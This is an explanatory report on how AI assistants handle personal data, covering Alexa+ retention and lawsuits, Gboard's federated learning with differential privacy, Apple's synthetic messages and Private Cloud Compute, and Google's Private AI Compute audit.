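The new features belong to Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models that can hold longer conversations and use a person's files. Its data rules cover much more than recordings. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, when a user links an email account, Amazon stores content from the emails in its cloud, including contacts and upcoming events. It uses that content to provide and improve its services, without giving the people who wrote the emails a choice.

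Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets users continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark made to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. The mode stays on after a user leaves Alexa+ unless they switch it off.

Amazon shares some information from Alexa+ with other companies. If a user asks a music service through Alexa+ to make a holiday playlist, Amazon may tell that service about the user's earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beach destinations. The user might well like the playlist, but may not expect a music company to learn their travel plans.

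Deletion is still incomplete, although Amazon now discloses this. If a user deletes a document shared with Alexa+, Amazon may keep text extracted from it, summaries of it and descriptions of its images. For example, if someone uploads a hospital letter and then deletes it, Amazon may keep a summary of the diagnosis. Amazon may also keep copies of data that it has separated from the user's account, and systems it has already trained on the data.

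Amazon trains its machine-learning models on requests to Alexa, and people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them. Users can restrict the use of their voice recordings for this purpose. Amazon now removes children's profiles after 18 months without use, in line with the 2023 order, but it still trains its models on requests from active child users.

### Lawsuits by users

Alexa users are pursuing their own claims in the 2021 case *Garner v. Amazon*. They allege that Alexa recorded private conversations without consent and that Amazon used the recordings for its own purposes, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms representing them. In July 2025 the judge allowed people who had registered an Alexa device to sue as a group under Washington State's consumer protection law. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified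 in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) reported that people who had not registered one could not seek damages as a group under state wiretap laws, because they had no way to count how many times each person was recorded without authorization.

Amazon asked an appeals court to review the decision, saying that it discloses its use of recordings for training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025). The trial court then decided much of the case on the basis of disclosure. *Amazon Shakes Bulk Of Alexa Users' Secret Recordings Suit* (Grande, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge found Amazon had clearly told users that Alexa could activate by accident. The ruling ended the consumer protection claims but let some wiretap claims continue, including federal claims over accidental activations, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon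 wins partial dismissal in Alexa wiretapping class action*.

The surviving wiretap claims belong to people who had not registered a device but lived with someone who had. A notice to the device's owner is a weaker defence against a housemate who never agreed to it. But each of them has to sue individually, and the cost could easily exceed anything they might win. The registered users asked the judge in April to restore their group claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

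A separate Illinois case concerns voice ID, the feature that users lose if they choose not to save recordings. A judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created a voiceprint on or after 27 June 2014. They allege that Amazon broke the state's biometric privacy law. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that the case had not settled as of 7 October 2026 and that mediation was scheduled for 29 October.

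## Learning from phones without collecting their text: Gboard and Apple Intelligence

Amazon improves Alexa partly by storing requests and training on them. Google and Apple have each built a way to learn from private text without reading it. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, trains small language models on what people type and combines the results from thousands of phones. Apple writes synthetic messages, which imitate real ones, and has each phone pick those closest to its user's email. Both methods add random noise to achieve differential privacy.

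### Federated learning in Gboard

Gboard's models suggest the next word, complete phrases and correct typing errors. People do not type chats the way they write web pages, so Google wants to train these models on real typing. It does this through federated learning, which Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) traces back to a proof of concept in 2017. In its original form, the method works in rounds:

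1. Google's server sends the current model to a group of phones that are charging, idle and on Wi-Fi.
2. Each phone trains its copy of the model on text stored on the phone.
3. The phone sends back an "update", a list of how much each of the model's internal numbers changed. The text stays where it is.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and begins another round.

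A model goes through hundreds or thousands of training rounds before Google releases it. If a new slang word spreads, many phones send updates that make the word more likely, and the shared model starts to suggest it.

An update can reveal what the user typed even though it contains no text, because it depends on that text. Suliman and Leith (2022) showed in *Two Models are Better than One* that someone who obtained a phone's update for Gboard's next-word model could recover the typed words with high accuracy, and often the sentences too. Adding noise on the phone did not stop their attack.

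A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates, not any individual update. The finished model may still have memorized an unusual phrase from a single phone, so Google also needed to limit how much any one phone could affect it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares what a computation would produce with and without one person's data. A computation M is differentially private if

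Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that M, which must involve some randomness, gives a result in S when run on D. The constant e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the probabilities for D and D′ may be, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in a million. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, in either order.

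If ε and δ are both zero, no person's data affects the result, so everyone is protected but the company learns nothing. As ε grows, the result can depend more on any one person's data.

Randomized response, an old survey technique, shows how this works. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 phone owners have looked for a divorce lawyer. Each phone reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from an owner who has looked as from one who has not, and the reverse holds for a "no". So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ is zero.

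One answer is weak evidence. If the company thought there was a 20% chance that a particular owner had looked, a "yes" would raise its estimate to only 43%.

The total is much more informative. If 20% of owners have looked, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.35. If nobody had looked, false reports would still produce a share of 25%, and each percentage point of owners who have looked adds half a point. The company can therefore recover the 20% by calculating (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5.

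With 10,000 phones, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so the estimate will usually land between 18% and 22%. Honest answers would give a standard error of 0.4 points, and the company would need more than five times as many phones to match that. With only 100 phones, the standard error is over nine points, which makes the survey close to useless.

### Clipping, noise and the published figures

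A phone in that survey sends a single yes or no, but a Gboard update contains millions of numbers, any of which could be large. Google therefore has to cap the size of each update before adding noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works.

The phone treats its update as a vector and measures the vector's length. If the length is above a limit C, the phone clips the update by shrinking every number in proportion until the length equals C. For the British English next-word model, Google could set C at 5, so an update of length 20 would shrink to a quarter of its size and one of length 3 would stay the same. The server then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 7 × C, or seven times the most that one phone can contribute. This noise hides a habit found on only one phone, but a habit found on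 thousands of phones adds up enough to remain detectable, which is why Google used at least 6,500 phones in each round.

Xu and colleagues report the privacy loss mainly as zCDP, a related measure that is easier to add up over many rounds. Their next-word models have zCDP values from 0.25 to 1.86, where smaller values mean stronger protection. For seven models that re-rank suggestions while the user types, they also report ε, from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for European Portuguese, with δ at one in ten billion.

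These are large values of ε. In the divorce survey, one person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of 3. At an ε of 5.13 the permitted factor is about 170, and at 9.56 it is about 14,000. These are worst-case bounds, and real attackers may learn far less. Xu and colleagues note that an earlier Google model with clipping and noise, but no formal guarantee, had done well in direct tests for memorized text. They also compare their figures with the US Census Bureau's, whose zCDP was above 2.6. The comparison makes Gboard's settings look normal for a large institution, but it doesn't show that they are safe for private messages.

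People who use a less common language get weaker protection because each phone can take part in training more often. Its owner's privacy loss grows each time, so Google makes phones wait between two and six days before taking part again. For Brazilian Portuguese, Google had an estimated 16.6 million phones, and no phone took part more than three times in 3,600 rounds. For Portugal it had about 830,000, and a phone could take part eight times in 530 rounds. The bound on privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.45 for Brazil and 1.86 for Portugal.

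The noise made little difference to users. In live use, the new model was 0.11% more accurate than an earlier US English model trained without differential privacy, and people picked its suggestions 0.39% less often.

Google added the noise on its server, so users had to trust it to do so. Only the US English and Spanish next-word models also had versions trained with secure aggregation, which was slower. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard production model trained on user data had come from federated learning with differential privacy.

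### Synthetic typing data

*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that phones can reliably train models of only about 10 million parameters this way. Gboard's proofreading feature runs on Gemini Nano, which has billions of parameters. For larger models, Google generates the training text and uses private typing only to judge how realistic that text is.

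Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used large language models to select public web text on topics people might discuss on their phones, rewrite it as chat, and invent new conversations. Xu and Zhang report that training a small next-word model first on this text made it 22.8% more accurate than training it first on ordinary web text. Further training on real typing still improved the model significantly, so the synthetic text did not fully replace users' data.

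Training a proofreading model requires pairs of sentences, one faulty and one correct. Zhang and colleagues told a Gemini model to act as an English teacher, add mistakes its students might make, and then correct them. For example, it changed "a store that has nice furniture" to "a store that have nice furnitures". They discarded the roughly 40% of examples in which the correction did not match the original sentence. A separate program then added typing errors, such as swapped or missing letters.

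The next step introduced private data. Two small models scored how likely each sentence was. One was trained only on public web pages, and the other was also trained on users' typing, with differential privacy at ε below 10. If the second model gave a sentence a higher likelihood than the first did, the sentence probably resembled real typing, so it received more weight. This weighting did not add to users' privacy loss, because anything computed from a differentially private model without going back to the data keeps the same guarantee.

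In live tests, the complete method improved key measures of the proofreader by 2.47% to 7.18%. Those gains include the effect of having much more synthetic data, and the private weighting may account for only a small part of them.

### Training on encrypted text

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Gboard system that trains models on Google's servers instead of on phones. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it. The servers can decrypt the data only inside sealed hardware, and only for programs that Google has published in a public log, which the phone checks before uploading. Inside the hardware, the program trains the model with differential privacy, and Google receives the finished model without seeing the text. Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* describes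 an earlier use of secure server hardware to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary.

Google still calls this federated learning. In 2024 its researchers redefined the term by users' control over their data and over what programs may do with it, rather than by where the computing happens. Users may well have the older meaning in mind. Google tells them in *Learn how Gboard gets better* that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". Under the new system, that is true only in the sense that Google cannot read what it receives.

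The change improves the privacy figures. Under the old system, phones had to be available at the right moment and finish their work without interruption. Over 38 days, training for a Japanese model reached only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones, disproportionately those that were often plugged in. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. With more contributors and a planned schedule, each phone takes part less often, so the same level of privacy needs less noise.

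Daly and colleagues tested an English model on groups of 3.5 million devices. Its zCDP was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, and people typed just as fast. This lowers ε from roughly 8.3 to 4.7 by the standard conversion, with δ again at one in ten billion. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Outsiders can now also inspect the program that adds the noise. But a flaw in the new hardware could expose the text directly, whereas a flaw in the old system might have exposed an update, from which an attacker would have had to reconstruct the words. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. They have used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, so it does not yet offer a way to train a full assistant.

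### Apple's synthetic messages

In April 2025 Apple described two ways of learning from phones whose owners share analytics with it. The simpler one finds popular requests for Genmoji, which are emoji that a model draws from a typed description. Apple polls random phones on whether a fragment such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat" has appeared on them. A phone may send the true answer or a random one, much as in randomized response. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

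Polling does not work for email because two people rarely write the same one, so Apple's second method looks for similar messages. Apple first has a language model write many messages on different topics, without drawing on any user's mail. One example is an invitation to play tennis the next day. Apple then converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones.

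Each phone computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic message with the closest embedding. If a friend has emailed to ask whether Sunday's badminton is still on, the tennis invitation will probably be closer than a notice about a late parcel. The phone then sends Apple a noisy signal indicating which message was closest. Apple adds up the signals and learns which synthetic messages are selected most often across all phones, but not which one any particular phone selected. It can use the most popular messages to train or test its models, or vary them, for example by changing "tennis" to "soccer", and send out the new set for another round.

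Apple's method resembles a research technique called Private Evolution. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) describes its general form. Each private record casts one vote for the nearest candidate, and the votes form a histogram. The technique releases only this histogram with random noise added. It then produces the next set of candidates from the noisy histogram and the previous candidates, which causes no further privacy loss.

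In Apple's version, the phone adds noise to the signal before sending it. Users therefore don't have to trust a server to add the noise, as Gboard's users did, but the totals are less accurate. With the same ε, a trusted server running the divorce survey could have collected 10,000 honest answers and added noise equal to only about one phone's answer to the total.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic text can compete with training on phones. Hou et al. (2024), in *PrE-Text*, tested a related method at ε values of 1.29 and 7.58 and concluded that it can be the better option. It took a ninth as many rounds as training on phones and a hundredth as much communication per round. *PrE-Text* also notes that developers can reuse the text without further loss of privacy. Apple's own account has no comparable results, so it is unclear how much the method has improved its email summaries.

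Another limit of the method is that phones can choose only among messages Apple has generated. A dialysis patient's phone might pick a general hospital reminder because no closer match is available. This protects the patient's privacy, but Apple's models may learn little about the mail of people with unusual lives.

Apple has since widened the programme. Apple first used synthetic messages in test versions of its software, and planned to use the Genmoji method for image tools, writing tools and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees. By September 2026 Apple's privacy notice covered trends in "the content processed by Apple Intelligence", without limiting this to particular features. Apple also uses common phrases to make some Genmoji in advance. A phone can fetch one of these through a cryptographic protocol that hides from Apple which one it fetched.

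These methods are no longer Apple's only way to improve its foundation models with users' data. In June 2026, Apple repeated its promise not to train them on people's interactions, but iOS 27, released in September, made an exception for anyone who turns on Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that the setting lets Apple use text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes a passage confirming that only this use of the data is new.

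### Limits of the guarantee

| | Gboard, training on phones | Gboard, training on servers | Apple's synthetic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A clipped update | Encrypted training data | A noisy signal naming the closest message |
| Where the noise enters | Google's server | Sealed server hardware | The phone |
| Published privacy loss | zCDP of 0.25 to 1.86 for next-word models | zCDP of 0.215 for the best model in a live test | None in Apple's account |
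| User's choice | Can opt out | Can opt out | Must opt in to Device Analytics |

The strength of differential privacy depends on a parameter, ε, which the company chooses. Apple's description of its method does not give a value for ε. The threshold of "hundreds of people" shows how common a phrase must be before Apple can detect it, but not how much a single signal might reveal about the phone that sent it.

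Privacy loss also adds up with repeated answers. If a phone in the divorce survey answered the same question ten times, with new noise each time, ε would rise from 1.1 to about 11, and the factor of 3 would become 3^10, or 59,049. Typically, seven or eight of the ten answers would be true, so anyone who could link them could probably work out the owner's real answer.

Google's figures account for repeated rounds, but each covers only one model. A German phone that helped train both the next-word model (0.48) and the re-ranking model (0.89) could have a combined zCDP of 1.37, and later models would add to it. Apple's description gives no limit on how many rounds a phone may join over its lifetime.

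The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one contribution. A guarantee that covers a single message would do much less for a man who has sent fifty emails about his divorce, because the privacy losses from all fifty could add up. Gboard's guarantee is stronger because it covers everything a device contributes to a model. But it applies to each device separately, so the zCDP bound is four times as high for someone who types on both a phone and a tablet. Apple does not specify whether its guarantee applies to one email, one signal or everything a phone sends.

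Even a strong privacy guarantee for each person does not protect a secret that many people know. Suppose 600 pupils at a school type a rumour about the same girl. Differential privacy protects each pupil because no single phone has much effect on the result, but the girl's name remains detectable through the noise because so many pupils typed it. Genmoji polling could pick up a phrase about her if enough pupils asked for a picture of it. Apple's synthetic messages carry less of this risk because a model writes them, so their wording does not come from anyone's phone.

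User consent is a weaker protection here than the mathematics. Users allow Apple to compare synthetic messages with their email by turning on the general setting for sharing device analytics. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) describes that data as hardware details, performance statistics and information on how people use their devices and apps, along with some locations, such as where a call ended. The notice mentions differential privacy but not email. Someone who turned on the setting to help Apple fix crashes would have little reason to expect that their phone might also analyze their recent emails.

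Apple's *iCloud Analytics & Privacy* states more directly that a separate setting lets Apple analyze snippets of email from the user's Apple Account after applying privacy techniques. Users can turn off both settings in the same menu, but people who send them email can't turn off either setting for them.

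## Siri AI and the private cloud servers behind it

Apple uses synthetic messages to learn about email in general without collecting anyone's emails. But an assistant needs the email itself to answer a question about it, and the models that handle harder questions are too large to run on a phone. Siri AI, the assistant that Apple introduced on 8 June 2026 and released with iOS 27 in September, therefore sends some personal data to servers. Apple says nobody, including its own staff, can read the data there.

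Google supplied much of the technology. In January, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Apple would base its next foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google's AI and Nvidia's chips* lists five resulting models, two for devices and three for servers, and describes them as distilled from Gemini. Distillation usually means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

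The company that built a model does not necessarily receive the requests sent to it. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple executives told reporters that Siri AI does not use the Gemini app, Google Assistant, Google Search or the systems that serve Google's own customers. Some requests run on computers in Google's data centres, but Apple controls the software that handles them.

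### Three places a request may run

According to The Next Web, simple tasks stay on the device, moderately complex ones go to Apple's own servers, and the most demanding go to Google Cloud. Apple calls both groups of servers Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The examples of work for Google Cloud in Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* are complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use", in which a model uses apps or other software to carry out a task.

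Users do not choose where their requests are processed. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices before Siri AI existed. They found that the system made the choice in the background and offered no setting to use only local models. Proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, while summarizing a text and suggesting a reply to an email used a server. The researchers list the automatic previews in Mail as running locally, which doesn't support their warning that turning on Apple's AI features sends all of a user's emails to servers for summaries.

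A feature can also move from the device to the cloud. In those tests, Apple's Image Playground app generated pictures on the device, but by September 2026 Apple was using the app as its example of a task for PCC.

Users can turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report in the privacy settings to keep an exportable record of the requests their device sends to PCC. Some features also warn users in advance. 9to5Mac (2026) found a prompt in Apple's office apps telling users that generating shapes would send their data to Google Cloud, and a similar prompt in Apple's Freeform drawing app.

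### A request to the servers, step by step

Suppose a man asks Siri to summarize twelve emails from his brother about moving their mother into a care home, and the phone decides that this needs a server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and Dittmar and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Ahead of time, the phone proves to an Apple identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens, which work like prepaid tickets.
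2. The phone assembles the request, which consists of the prompt (including the emails), the model it wants and some settings.
3. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the phone a small set of servers likely to be free. It knows which model the request needs but not who is asking.
4. The phone checks what software those servers are running and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can open it.
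5. The encrypted request travels through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's servers receive the request without the address.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server deletes the emails and the summary.

The tokens have to show that a phone is entitled to use the service without showing whose phone it is. Apple does this with blind signatures. In simplified form, Apple has a public key made up of two numbers, N and e, and a secret number d. The phone creates a random token m and a second random number r, and sends Apple

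m · r^e mod N

Apple signs the blinded value, m · r^e mod N, by raising it to the power d. The keys are built so that (r^e)^d equals r mod N, so the result is m^d · r mod N. The phone divides out r and keeps m^d, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the phone later uses the token, Apple can confirm the signature but can't match it to the moment of signing.

### The five requirements

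When Apple announced PCC in 2024, it set five requirements, which also apply to the Google Cloud version.

"Stateless computation" means a server may use personal data only to answer the request, and must keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes the request. The server also creates new encryption keys for its storage each time it restarts and discards the old ones, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

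Apple's second requirement, "enforceable guarantees", is that technology must enforce these limits, because a policy can fail. In an ordinary cloud service, an engineer fixing a fault in a load balancer might accidentally log thousands of readable requests. The same mistake in PCC wouldn't log readable requests, because its load balancers don't have the keys to decrypt them.

"No privileged runtime access" rules out special access for Apple's staff, even during an emergency. The servers have no general logging system and no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to control a computer from elsewhere. Only measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the servers.

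"Non-targetability" means that an attacker should not be able to target a particular person without attacking the whole system. Someone who took over a single server would see a small share of requests but could not direct a particular journalist's requests to it, because the load balancer has no information showing which requests are the journalist's. A wider attack would be more likely to be noticed.

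The fifth requirement, "verifiable transparency", is that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running what they inspected. This depends on a process called attestation. When a server starts, its hardware computes a measurement of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. A security chip signs the measurement with a key that Apple certified when it prepared the server. Before sending anything, the phone verifies the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove any without detection. If the measurement isn't there, the phone doesn't give that server the key to the request.

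The phone can only confirm that the software is on the list, so people have to judge whether it is safe. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the resources Apple provides for this, including a security guide, a virtual version of a server that runs on a Mac, and rewards for finding flaws. However, Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a phone may trust a release that no outsider has yet been able to examine.

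### Moving to Google's data centres

Apple designed the original PCC servers. It photographs their components at high resolution, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and has an independent observer monitor the checks. The Google Cloud machines combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip, so Apple needed protection against hardware it hadn't made.

One such protection is a ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Like the software log, it permits only additions. It is meant to counter supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a machine during manufacture or delivery. A substituted machine would be missing from the ledger, and adding it would leave a permanent record. The ledger can't reveal a flaw that was in a listed chip from the start.

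Attestation also depends on a root of trust, the hardware whose signature everyone accepts. If an attacker stole one manufacturer's signing keys, a compromised server could produce a report showing no tampering. Apple therefore requires software attestation for any component that could leak user data to use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Intel, NVIDIA and Google all supply security hardware for the system, but Apple does not specify in its announcement which pair covers which component.

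Cloud companies already rent out "confidential" virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory so that the company running the computer can't read it. Apple does not rely on this alone, because software outside the virtual machine may still extract information through side channels such as timing. Apple requires that outer software to meet the same standards. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the outer software for outsiders to inspect.

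Not all of these protections were ready in June. Apple wrote that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the rollout was still under way and that Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year. Apple does not appear to have announced since then that the full set is in place. It also didn't specify which protections were missing at first, so people who tried the preview could not judge the risk.

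Outside checks have also been slower to arrive. The Next Web noted in June that nobody had published an independent audit of the Google Cloud tier. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), issued with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers how Apple sets up PCC servers, but only up to 30 April 2026, before the Google Cloud launch.

### Whether the servers can train on requests

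If a server deletes the brother's emails as soon as it has summarized them, no transcript remains for a reviewer to grade or a later model to train on. This is a stronger protection than a right to deletion, because a company may delete the data but keep using a model trained on it, as Amazon's settlement showed. It is also stronger than a contract, because if PCC works as designed, Google never has readable data to train on. The Next Web reports that Apple's agreement with Google bars Google from training on Apple users' data, but points out that a future deal could drop the ban.

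Private Cloud Compute (PCC) protects only the copy of a conversation on the server. The conversation also stays in the user's Siri history, and Apple can collect it from people who opt in to sharing it. Apple may also record the approximate size of a request to PCC, the feature that made it and how long it took, but not its contents.

Apple also loses examples that its engineers could use to correct the model. If Siri AI gives a dangerous answer about a drug dose, the server doesn't keep that answer for them unless the user has opted in or reports the problem.

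However, a system can learn from data without storing the original. While a server holds a request, it could calculate a gradient, the set of adjustments that would make a model fit that example better, and save only that. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether attestation would reveal this in Apple Reference Image, a system that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that they are genuine.

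The researchers built two small servers that processed photographs, one of which also saved a gradient for each photograph. They added both programs to an approved list and sent 27 photographs to each server. Both servers passed every attestation check and returned identical pictures, and the one that saved gradients was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower. When the researchers took the gradient-saving program off the list, the client rejected it, which showed that the checks were working.

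The saved file, about 48 kilobytes for each photograph, was effectively a copy of a 64-by-64-pixel version of the picture. In the simple network they used, each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input x by a set of weights W and adds a number b, called the bias. For a single example, the gradients are related by

∇W = ∇b · x

so dividing the first by the second gives back x. If three pixels have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the bias gradient is 0.1, the server stores 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, and anyone holding the file can divide by 0.1 to recover the pixels. Other kinds of network, or gradients averaged over many pictures, can make recovery much harder.

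Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this, and their servers lacked many of PCC's restrictions. A real PCC program would also need a way to send the gradient off the server or keep it through a restart. Apple publishes its software so that researchers can inspect it, whereas nobody in the experiment inspected the approved programs. Still, the result shows that attestation alone can't establish that a server isn't learning from requests, so someone has to examine the approved software and what it is allowed to store and send.

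### Data outside the servers' protection

PCC does not control what the phone includes in a request. The server would delete the brother's emails whether the phone sent one or all twelve, but sending fewer would expose less if a server failed.

Siri AI gets current information by searching the web, and these searches are protected differently. Apple's example is a question about the time of the next solar eclipse. Someone looking for care homes might prompt a search that includes a town, a budget and the word "dementia". Apple may store that query by default, and Matthew Green warned that the search itself can be revealing.

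Siri AI can also find content and take actions in other companies' apps if their developers allow it. When it adds a note to a family-organizer app, for example, that app receives the text. Apple's promise that PCC will delete the request does not bind the app's developer, who may store the note for years or share it.

The optional ChatGPT extension sends requests to OpenAI instead of PCC, so OpenAI's policies apply to people who are signed in. When Apple announced the feature in 2024, it said that OpenAI would not store requests from people who weren't signed in. Apple's exportable report includes requests to extensions, so users can at least see when a request was sent to another company.

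### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system for its Pixel phones on 11 November 2025. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) says the system lets Gemini models process sensitive data in the cloud without anyone but the user having access to it, "not even Google". It was first used for suggestions from Magic Cue and for summarizing recordings in more languages. The models run on Google's own AI chips, and the servers around them use sealed areas of ordinary processors.

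Google paid the security company NCC Group to examine the system before launch. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and November 2025, including 15 person-days on the public report. They reviewed the overall design, the encrypted connection, the server that receives requests, the relay that hides internet addresses and the log of approved software. They did not review the phone apps or the AMD technology that seals the processors.

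None of NCC Group's eleven findings was rated high or critical. Three were medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings were ways to overload the system by exhausting its memory. The third could affect privacy. A phone contacts one server to prove that it is genuine and another to submit its request. If only one phone did this at a given moment, someone at Google who could see both servers' records could work out whose request it was. Google replied that the large number of users makes such matching difficult. Anderson and colleagues agreed, but still called timing the most prominent privacy risk because a lone insider might be able to exploit it and would probably escape detection.

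Their wider conclusion is less favorable than Google's announcement. They found strong protection against a rogue employee, but wrote that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data. A central Google system called Borg Prime verifies which servers are genuine, and a phone relies on that check. If Google made Borg Prime approve an altered server, that server could copy requests elsewhere. An Apple device instead checks each server against a public log itself.

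| | Apple's own PCC servers | PCC on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips | Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | Google AI chips, with AMD technology sealing the other servers |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| What outsiders can examine | Software images and some source code | Apple has promised software images and access to live servers | Published fingerprints; in 2025, a full check required access granted by Google |
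| Outside examination | Dittmar and colleagues; Ernst & Young on server setup | No published audit as of June 2026 | NCC Group, for Google |

NCC Group also had to trust Google for parts of its review. The consultants couldn't access the internal system that handles crashes, so Google showed it to them over a screen share. They checked more than 370 connections to other Google services only lightly. Google said it would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

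### How far to trust the servers

Anderson and colleagues argue that some trust is unavoidable, because a server has to see a request in readable form to answer it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted, would remove that need but is far too slow for modern AI models. Their argument also applies to Apple, which approves its own software and could in principle approve a version that copies requests.

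If Apple altered the server software, the new version would have to appear in the public log. That makes a secret change riskier for Apple than breaking a promise in an ordinary privacy policy, which outsiders usually can't detect. But this deters Apple only if someone can understand the published software. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of its source code, and that outsiders can't rebuild the finished software from source to confirm that the two match. The published programs also lack the internal names that would make them easier to follow.

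Their tests confirmed that Apple devices use the PCC protocol, but showed that the servers didn't handle tokens as documented. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times, and tokens from one Mac worked on another. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code. These lapses mainly weaken Apple's defences against people who abuse the service. The tokens also affect privacy more directly, because a server that handles several requests could use them to tell that the requests came from the same device, though not whose it was. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

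Researchers have also found a more serious flaw in the servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of security flaws, describes how an attacker with a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information from older PCC software. Apple paid the outside researcher who found it $150,000, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Software can therefore pass attestation and still be unsafe, but Apple's openness and rewards can help researchers find such flaws.

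SC Media UK reports that attestation is vulnerable to attacks in which a device checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The attacks affect Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp, among others, and none of the seven countermeasures that researchers tested stopped them. The report doesn't name Apple, whose devices also require a certificate tied to each server's hardware. That should make substitution harder, but the attacks are still a reason to test the Google Cloud version too.

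## Gemini on Android: what trains the model and what is kept for safety

Google uses the name Gemini for two things on Android phones that handle personal data differently. Gemini Nano is a small model that runs on the phone and keeps no record of what it processes. The Gemini assistant, which opens when someone says "Hey Google", runs mostly on Google's servers and usually saves conversations there. Some Pixel features use Private AI Compute, but the privacy notice for the assistant's ordinary chats allows Google to store them, train on them and show some to human reviewers.

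### The model on the phone

Apps reach Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service in Android 14 and later. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, apps can use the model to proofread text, transcribe speech, translate, summarize recordings, spot scam messages and suggest chat replies, and the data for these tasks never goes to the cloud or to Google. Nano was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported in August that Google listed only seven phone models for the newest version, Gemini Nano 4, all of them new Pixels or Samsung foldables.

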